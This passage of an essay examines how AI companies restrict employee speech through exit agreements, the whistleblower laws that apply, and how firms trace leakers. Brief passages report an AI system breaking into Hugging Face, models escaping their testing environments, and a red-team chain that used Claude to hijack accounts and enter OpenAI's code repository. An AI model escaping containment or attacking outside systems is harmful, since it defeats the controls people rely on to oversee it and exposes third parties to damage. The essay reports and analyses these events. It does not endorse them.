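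These sales can weaken or strengthen an insider's incentive to stay quiet. A company can threaten to exclude staff from future share sales, but that threat has less force against an engineer who has already sold $10 million in shares. An employee still waiting to sell has a strong reason to avoid trouble, especially just before a listing.

After a company goes public, it eventually stops deciding who may sell its shares. Existing shareholders usually first have to wait out a lock-up, a period after the IPO in which they agree not to sell. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading in November 2026, while OpenAI was still private. Even after a lock-up ends, current employees can lose their unvested shares, which they normally forfeit if they quit or are fired.

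Locked-up equity does not silence everyone who holds it. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, holding about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until after the IPO and lock-up. The next morning he wrote on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell if they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him saying the shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth".

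Ho was arguing against his own financial interest, which makes his opinion more believable. But he was starting a company to sell training data to the same AI laboratories, so he presumably didn't expect them to punish him for speaking. He used his own name, but he was giving an opinion about a price, which is much less risky than leaking a document.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a model was trained, and a criminal could use an unfixed security flaw. Confidentiality agreements also let companies share information more widely, including with outside evaluators. Beth Barnes, head of research at the evaluation group METR and a former OpenAI employee, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that laboratories could trust her with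 confidential information.

There is also a case for non-disparagement clauses, though a weaker one. A dismissed employee may give an unfair account of what happened, and the company may be unable to correct it without revealing private facts about other staff. It seems reasonable to offer that person extra money not to complain about the dismissal. This would justify a narrow clause that the employee can openly acknowledge, but not a lifelong ban on criticism in return for equity the employee has already earned.

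### Evidence that contracts silence people

The leaked documents prove that OpenAI used equity to pressure people into signing. Piper reported that most of the former employees signed, and that those she spoke to were still nervous about retaliation after Altman's apology. One person asked for permission before mentioning their release, which is direct evidence that the secrecy clause delayed at least one disclosure.

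Barnes had signed OpenAI's agreement but could not recall ever considering its financial penalties when making decisions, and she assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought many researchers, including herself, had held back criticism of AI companies. In her experience, the main reasons were ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the companies' informal power. A company can, for example, collaborate less on research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

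On the morning of 17 May, before OpenAI had released anyone from the agreement, Leike wrote publicly that he was worried about the company's move away from a culture of safety. Either he had not signed the agreement or it did not stop him.

The contracts probably kept some important stories from reporters, but nobody knows how many. OpenAI's release of former staff from the non-disparagement clause offers a rough test, because criticism should have increased sharply afterwards if the clause had been the main restraint. A group of OpenAI insiders published an open letter the following month, but Platformer's headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, suggests they still left a lot out. Their confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had not lifted, are one likely reason. Current employees also had their jobs to consider, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in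 October 2026 probably gave them more reason to worry.

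## What the law protects when an employee speaks

Some laws override the confidentiality agreements that AI companies' employees sign, but most apply only if the employee speaks to certain recipients. No single American law covers all whistleblowers at private companies. They rely on a patchwork of federal laws for particular industries, state laws and court decisions, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. An employer can usually fire a worker whom none of these protects, because American employers don't need a reason to fire most employees.

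### Telling a manager

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important existing protection, because most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the state. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of any law or regulation to the government, or to someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. Section 1102.5 does not protect a report about something dangerous but legal.

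Federal securities law gives less protection to employees who report only to their managers. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports of fraud against shareholders, but mainly at listed companies. Its protections should have covered Anthropic since its share offering in November 2026, but mostly do not cover OpenAI, which is still private. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank lets employees go straight to a federal court and gives them double back pay if they win.

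Employees may also have practical reasons to avoid internal channels. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this, because if 90% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would account for 90% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky. AIWI also repeats a better-supported warning from the National Whistleblower Center that a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the employee's.

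### Telling the government

In September 2025, California adopted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for AI. The law defines those protections narrowly.

| | Scope of SB 53's whistleblower protection |
|---|---|
| Companies | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations |
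| Employees | Those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Information | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's own safety and transparency rules |
| Catastrophic risks | A single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight |
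| Recipients | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct the problem |

The catastrophic threshold of 50 lives or $1 billion of property is very high. When an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it carried out a cyberattack, one of the listed kinds of incident, but an employee who had foreseen the break-in would have struggled to argue that it threatened that much harm.

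California's AI law excludes most of a company's staff from its definition of a covered employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed this definition. LawAI describes an earlier draft that also covered contractors but required a risk to more than 100 people. The final version lowered that casualty threshold but protected fewer workers.

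Reporting a violation is much easier than reporting a danger. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that ignores its own framework breaks state law, and an employee who reports this doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. Staff outside the safety teams can also report the violation, under section 1102.5. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, leave out reports of violations when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

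These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may share them with other officials and, from 2027, must publish a yearly summary without names. The public may still never learn what a particular employee reported.

An employee can also go to the SEC to report a possible violation of securities law, such as a company misleading investors about a model's safety. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding such a report, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. In 2024 OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC that the company's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied this. Rule 21F-17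 protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not help an employee who took the same evidence to *The Wall Street Journal*.

### Telling a lawyer or an outside evaluator

An employee who asks a lawyer whether any of these laws applies may need to show the lawyer confidential documents. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney or a government official, as long as their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed in court under seal.

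This immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it protects against trade-secret claims but not against every claim for breach of contract. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher from retaliation for reporting a catastrophic but lawful risk to California's attorney general, but the federal immunity might not cover any trade secrets in the report.

Outside evaluators are neither attorneys nor government officials, and SB 53 does not list them as recipients. An engineer who sends test results to an evaluator without permission therefore has very little protection, even though the evaluator may understand the results better than any official. The engineer could still ask for help in general terms. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

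### Telling a reporter

American whistleblower laws rarely protect a private company's employee who goes to the press. SB 53, section 1102.5, Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley all list who may receive a protected report, and none includes journalists. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about weak controls on the company's financial data. In their case, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect leaks to the media.

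Federal government employees have more freedom to speak to reporters than engineers at AI companies, who have no equivalent right. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was cutting missions despite a warning about hijackings, and the agency later fired him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2015 because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure.

Labour law is the main exception. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, and this can include talking to reporters. California also forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing information about working conditions, though employers can still protect trade secrets. Workers who told a newspaper that their company made them review images of child abuse without support could have a good claim,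 but a researcher who said the same company's model was dangerous probably would not.

A 1953 Supreme Court case shows where the protection ends. During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal. AI researchers who publicly criticise a model without connecting the criticism to their own work or treatment would be in a similar position.

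State courts sometimes protect a fired whistleblower whom no statute covers, if the firing violates a clear public policy. LawAI points out that even lawyers find it hard to predict when a court will do so, which makes this protection a poor basis for deciding whether to call a reporter.

### One release and two possible reports

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California believes the company released a model without running a test that its published safety framework requires. The engineer has an internal email that seems to prove it.

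If the engineer sends the email to California's attorney general, the law protects them well. Breaking the framework would violate SB 53, so the engineer does not need to predict a catastrophe. SB 53 protects safety staff who report, and section 1102.5 protects other employees. The trade-secret immunity should apply too, because the engineer is reporting a suspected violation to an official in confidence. The engineer stays protected even if the company did do the test, as long as the suspicion was reasonable.

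If the company fires the engineer, the engineer must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. The attorney general can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for such a company. Anthropic, for example, took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

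If the engineer sends the same email to a reporter, none of this protection applies. The company can fire and sue the engineer for breaking the confidentiality agreement, even if the story is accurate and the newspaper was entitled to publish it. The reporter may have some legal right to keep the engineer's name secret, but that does not help the engineer if the company identifies them on its own.

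Doing both is also risky. The report to the attorney general stays protected, but the company can argue that it dismissed the engineer only for the leak, which is the kind of independent reason the law requires it to prove.

Small changes to the facts could also weaken the engineer's position. If the test appeared only in an unpublished internal policy, skipping it might not violate SB 53. It also might not be a violation if the company had less than $500 million in revenue, because smaller developers do not have to publish a framework.

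### The European rule

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects some disclosures to the press. Under Article 15, a person who has reported to the authorities, whether or not they reported internally first, may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. A person may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They may also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

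The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before then, it covered a concern about AI only if the concern fell within another listed field, such as product safety or data protection. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model without a promised test might breach it. The EU also launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

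An engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office could therefore report the missing test to the authorities, wait, and then speak to a newspaper with legal protection, but an engineer in San Francisco with the same email could not ordinarily rely on the directive. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has a separate 1998 law that can also protect disclosures to the press if they are reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain.

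The EU appendix to OpenAI's reporting policy (OpenAI, 2026) slightly overstates the protection in Article 15 of the directive. It suggests that an employee may go public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority", but under the directive an unanswered internal report is not enough by itself. An employee who relied on the appendix and went public without first reporting to an authority could lose the law's protection, unless an exception applied.

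### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers across the United States some of the protections that SB 53 gives a few workers in California. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The original bill was still pending in August, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

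The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect them when they report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could allow the theft of advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be illegal or catastrophic. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

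The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act, but not disclosures to the press. AIWI wants amendments to cover evaluators contracted to test models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. Without the second change, our engineer's report about a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if it also involved a federal violation or a serious danger.

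Two other proposals overlap with it. The Great American AI Act includes whistleblower protections but also aims to replace some state rules with national ones. It was a bipartisan draft that its sponsors had not formally introduced when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it in June. Three members of the House introduced the other proposal on 9 October 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Because the agency oversees most American businesses, the bill would probably cover AI companies too.

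### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, a few weeks after the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for broader protection in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, signed by name. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments.

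| What the letter asked for | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Partly adopted: OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic exempts safety concerns |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly adopted: SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel and share its reports with directors, but gives outside experts no role |
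| Freedom to raise risks in public while protecting trade secrets | Mostly informal: more than 1,300 workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", but OpenAI's reporting policy gives staff no general right to speak publicly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks when other routes have failed | No American law for private companies or published policy at OpenAI grants this; the EU's Article 15 comes closest |

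The fourth request was more limited than the letter's title suggests. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. Companies have since built such processes but have not accepted that staff may go public when those processes fail.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and a much longer version on 12 January 2026. It applies to contractors as well as employees. Anyone can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. Staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company.

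OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety differently from reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigate, and provide an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, its compliance team consults experts and may refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but under the policy this is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to check that the right people made the decision with enough information. This makes some sense, because colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. But it also means an employee may learn only that the right executives considered the danger and accepted it.

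The OpenAI policy that protects whistleblowers also lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, alongside fraud, theft and harassment. OpenAI expects its staff to report misconduct, which includes reporting colleagues who talk to the press.

AIWI found that the new version of OpenAI's policy wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the stronger compliance team, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines. However, the policy omits several things that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports to directors and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may still do these things. The policy also has no appeals process, and outside the EU it does not commit OpenAI to asking for consent before revealing a whistleblower's identity. Employees may be unable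 to go to court to enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate, except where a law already protects them.

AIWI's score is useful but rough. It does not separate the recommendations OpenAI fully met from those it partly met, and it is based on a document, not on how OpenAI treats people who complain. AIWI is also too hopeful when it takes the fact that anyone can use the anonymous line as a sign that OpenAI regards all its employees as covered by SB 53. A company can let everyone use a hotline without conceding that they all have the same legal rights.

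Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and updated it in March 2026. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published, and outside evaluation organisations appear to be able to report to Anthropic through the policy's reporting channel. That would be valuable, since an evaluator may notice a skipped test before any employee complains. But the channel does not let Anthropic's staff report to evaluators.

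AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, though they may have had unpublished ones. xAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a non-public policy. Meta and Alphabet did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

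### The case against protecting leaks to the press

AI companies object most strongly to whistleblower laws that might expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on these grounds. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, however. LawAI, which favours stronger protection, shares part of the concern. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring someone who knew them. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. OpenAI makes a similar national security argument for protecting trade secrets.

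A regulator can keep a document secret while it investigates and drop the matter if the employee was wrong, but a newspaper cannot take back a story that competitors have already read. Executives also worry that they could not run a company if any employee who lost an argument could give the documents to a reporter and call it whistleblowing.

These reasons justify leaving some leaks unprotected, but not all of them. A law could exclude model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and technical methods, and still protect an employee who revealed that a company had skipped a safety test. Regulators may ignore a report or lack the staff to understand it. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media. They may not be typical, and the reporter admits to benefiting when companies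 ignore complaints. But their experience suggests that a rule requiring people to try the authorities first would exclude few serious whistleblowers.

The European rule is a reasonable model for this, though its three-month wait is long enough for an AI company to release an unsafe model and replace it with another before the employee is free to speak. The exception for imminent danger might allow the employee to speak sooner, but they would have to decide whether it applied before any court had ruled on the question.

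## How companies trace leaks and restrict access to information

An American engineer who gives a company document to a newspaper usually has no legal protection and can lose their job if the employer identifies them. After a leak, companies search their own records for the source. They also try to prevent leaks by limiting how many people have access to sensitive information.

### From a published story to a list of names

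Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI company has delayed a model, gives the new release date and quotes a message about a failed test. The company's security team would first list the separate facts in the article, because different employees may have known each one. For each fact, the team would look for every file, chat channel, email and meeting in which it appeared before publication, and list who had access. It would then check which names are on every list.

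Small details in an article can shorten the lists of possible sources. If the company decided on a Tuesday to move the release from 3 March to 10 March and the article gives the old date, the source probably hadn't seen anything written after that Tuesday. If the article includes an odd phrase that appears in only one draft of a message, that suggests which draft reached the reporter.

Permission settings show who could open a file. Access logs record which accounts opened or downloaded it, usually a much shorter list. But the logs don't show who read the file on a colleague's screen or heard about it in a meeting.

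Monitoring software on work laptops and phones can record when somebody prints a file, copies it to a memory stick or uploads it to a personal account. It helps companies trace leaked documents more than spoken leaks, because it can't record what an engineer tells a friend over dinner.

A company can also send each recipient a copy of a document with slightly different wording or punctuation. Twelve places with two possible versions each give 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, enough for everyone in a company of 4,000 to get a unique copy. If a newspaper prints the whole text, the company can match it to one copy. If it quotes only a sentence containing three of those places, the company can narrow the search only to about 500 people, because three places give just eight combinations. Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the recipient leaked the document, since they may have forwarded it to someone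 else or left it open on a desk.

### Four names out of 4,000

Take an invented company of 4,000 people. A story contains three facts: 800 employees had access to one, 400 to another and 200 to the last. If access to each fact was independent of access to the others, the number of people who could have seen all three is

4,000 × 800/4,000 × 400/4,000 × 200/4,000 = 4.

Chance alone would put about four of the 4,000 suspects on every list, even if the reporter had learned everything from an investor, so narrowing the suspects to four doesn't show that any of them leaked. If one employee did see all three facts and leak them, the company should expect to find that person alongside about four innocent colleagues. Without other evidence, each of those five would have a 20% chance of being the source.

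The calculation also assumes that one person supplied all three facts, but reporters usually try to talk to several people. If three employees each supplied one fact, none of them has to be on all three lists, and everyone on all three may be innocent. The company would have to consider anyone with access to at least one fact, about 1,264 people. If the security team thinks there is an even chance that several people talked, the 20% falls to roughly 10%.

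People who work on the same project read the same documents, so someone who knows one leaked fact is usually more likely to know the others. If a leak contains three facts, and all 200 people who knew the least widely shared one also knew the other two, cross-checking who had access still leaves 200 possible sources.

| What happened | Whom the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| One source, with independent access to the three facts | The source and about 4 innocent people |
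| The same, but logs show that only 50 of the 200 people opened the most restricted file | The source and about 1 innocent person |
| One source, and everyone who knew the most restricted fact knew the others | 200 people |
| Three sources with one fact each, and independent access | About 1,264 people |

Some innocent people will appear on almost every list of suspects because their jobs let them open far more files than an ordinary engineer can. They include executives' assistants, IT administrators and the security team itself. Comparing the lists for ten stories instead of one would help to clear most engineers, but the same assistant might be on all ten, which would prove very little because handling executives' documents is the assistant's job.

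Investigators therefore need more than overlapping access, such as a record of someone sending the document out or an admission. But an employer can usually dismiss someone without such evidence, so requiring it is the company's choice.

### OpenAI's search with ChatGPT

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the text of a news article to a version that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It looks for files and channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources. Palazzolo, in *Source*, describes it as cross-referencing articles with access logs.

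Slack, a workplace messaging app, makes such a search especially powerful at OpenAI. Palazzolo's *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* reports that, according to former employees, everyone at the then 3,000-person company used it constantly to discuss their work. Slack keeps a written record of conversations that might happen in person at other companies, along with a list of the people who could read them.

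The Information relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anybody this way. The Decoder suggests that the tool may be based on an internal AI agent that answers staff questions using Slack messages and other company documents, which OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. This is plausible, but the report did not establish it.

Unlike a keyword search, a language model can recognise the same fact in different words. A search for "delay" would miss a message that the launch was "slipping to spring". The model would also be much faster than a person reading thousands of channels. But it doesn't solve the problem of many people having access to the same information, and a more thorough search may produce a longer list of suspects, because it finds more places where the fact appeared. Managers may also trust a fluent explanation naming three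 suspects more than a spreadsheet with the same three names, though the evidence is no better.

The story may have discouraged leaks whether or not the tool works, since employees can't tell how good it is. OpenAI may therefore have been happy to see it published, though there is no evidence that the company authorised the leak.

A search for leakers can also expose people the law protects. An employee who gathers documents for California's attorney general may leave the same traces in the logs as one who gathers them for a newspaper. A company that punishes the employee without finding out who the documents were for could be retaliating against a protected whistleblower.

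### Tenting

Compartmentalisation means giving each employee access only to the information their job requires. OpenAI's staff call their version "tenting". The *Financial Times* described it in July 2025, citing several unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only employees cleared for a project could see its code and data. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

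OpenAI also required fingerprint scans to enter some areas and kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers. Its other internal systems could connect to outside networks only with explicit approval. The company hired Dane Stuckey from the data company Palantir to run information security and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board.

OpenAI and a person close to its security team gave slightly different reasons for the changes. The person said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it was investing in security generally, not responding to a particular incident, The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports. Both may be right, because OpenAI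 had started tightening its rules in 2024, before DeepSeek's release.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Tenting would do little to prevent this, because anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its outputs without entering OpenAI's offices. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers are better suited to preventing the theft of model weights, and restricted meetings to preventing leaks about unreleased models.

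According to The Decoder, DeepSeek employees have to surrender their passports and may not travel freely outside China. This measure restricts people instead of files, presumably because a researcher can remember the main idea behind a new training method. An American company could not lawfully confiscate its engineers' passports.

### A shared store of code

Although OpenAI was using tenting by 2025, later reporting describes a company that still shared a great deal internally. In November 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anybody with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The story, reprinted as AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five people familiar with the company's practices.

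The five people said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They worried that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

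OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. This largely reconciles Reuters' story with the earlier accounts of tenting, since OpenAI seems to have guarded its weights and some important projects closely while leaving much of its everyday code open to staff.

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who led an effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source. On 2 November, the day before Reuters' story, OpenAI announced a new round of security tests with an outside firm, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).

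Outsiders had meanwhile shown that the employees had a point. Researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached the shared repository in under 72 hours. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how the researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two serious flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then entered the repository through one employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They submitted one harmless code change and stopped without reading the source code.

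The break-in also shows a weakness in tracing leaks through access logs, which identify an account but not the person using it. If a criminal had copied files through that employee's account and passed them to a reporter, the logs could have pointed to an innocent person.

### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco offices found a small recording device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors allege he hid the device to record confidential conversations.

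According to an FBI affidavit described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), Alfozan had asked an internal OpenAI assistant about six weeks earlier which rooms held at least six people, where important meetings took place, and where external partners usually met. Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that he used an internal tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

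Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan had no access to it, so if the allegation is true, the usual list of people with access would have omitted the person responsible. OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was put there, but cameras elsewhere in its offices had recorded him nearby on ten days in September. OpenAI then worked with the FBI, and a new camera in the room filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a second circuit board of the same make in a bag he had left in a printer room.

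Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files from a copy of the device's memory card, so it isn't known whether the device recorded anything. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that OpenAI fired him.

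Some former employees told Reuters that they weren't surprised, but the case does not show that OpenAI's loose rules about code were to blame. The room was already restricted, and nobody has suggested that the repository helped anyone plant a microphone. The internal assistant is more relevant, because a tool that can find any fact in the company's records will help both a security team looking for a leaker and an employee looking for the right room to bug. The tool's records of his questions later became evidence. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s question about whether those records had alerted the company before staff found the device.

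AI companies have had reason to fear insiders. A federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two companies based in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. But restrictions that protect model weights from spies may also prevent an engineer who wants to warn the public from seeing safety test results.

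### What secrecy costs a company

Tenting slows research. Employees told the *Financial Times* that it made working with other teams harder, and one recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". An engineer outside the tent might spend a month on a problem that colleagues inside it had already solved. OpenAI later gave more people access to what they needed without clearing them for everything else, so the worst of these problems may have been specific to the first version.

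These delays are also the main reason a company might leave its systems too open. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. DePue was writing about the industry's priorities, but the five people who spoke to Reuters described something similar at OpenAI.

The harm to internal debate is harder to measure. Employees cannot object to a plan they haven't heard of, and those who have heard of it may be afraid to ask an uncleared colleague for a second opinion. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever its merits, probably made others more cautious about whom they consult.

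Restricting access can also leave fewer people able to notice a danger. If each person who can see a project has a 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 200 people spots it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people, the chance drops to about 18%. If the company chose 20 experts who each had a 10% chance, the group's chance would be about 88%, roughly the same as for the 200 people. But the experts might all miss a flaw in something none of them understands. The managers who choose the team may also be the ones who most want to release the model.

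Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environments in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. Stricter limits on access might have kept the two employees from seeing the problem at all. Wider access would not have helped either, because the executives already had the warning and did not act on it.

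Leaders have reason to tell staff less because staff meetings and memos leak. After Amodei had to apologise for his message about the Pentagon, for example, any chief executive might have decided to write something blander next time. Staff would then know less about why their company made its decisions, and might learn of some decisions from the press.

Telling staff does not always lead to a quick leak. In April 2023 OpenAI told employees that a hacker had breached the company, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. Fortune (2024) reports that the breach stayed out of the news until July 2024, about 15 months later. The employees' discretion spared OpenAI some embarrassment but also kept its customers from learning about the breach.

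## Dismissals for alleged leaking

OpenAI dismissed employees for alleged leaking in April 2024 and autumn 2026, and Meta did so in February 2025. Leaking meant different things in the three cases, and included talking to outside safety researchers as well as to reporters.

### The memo to OpenAI's board

In April 2024 The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman five months earlier. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what either man was supposed to have leaked.

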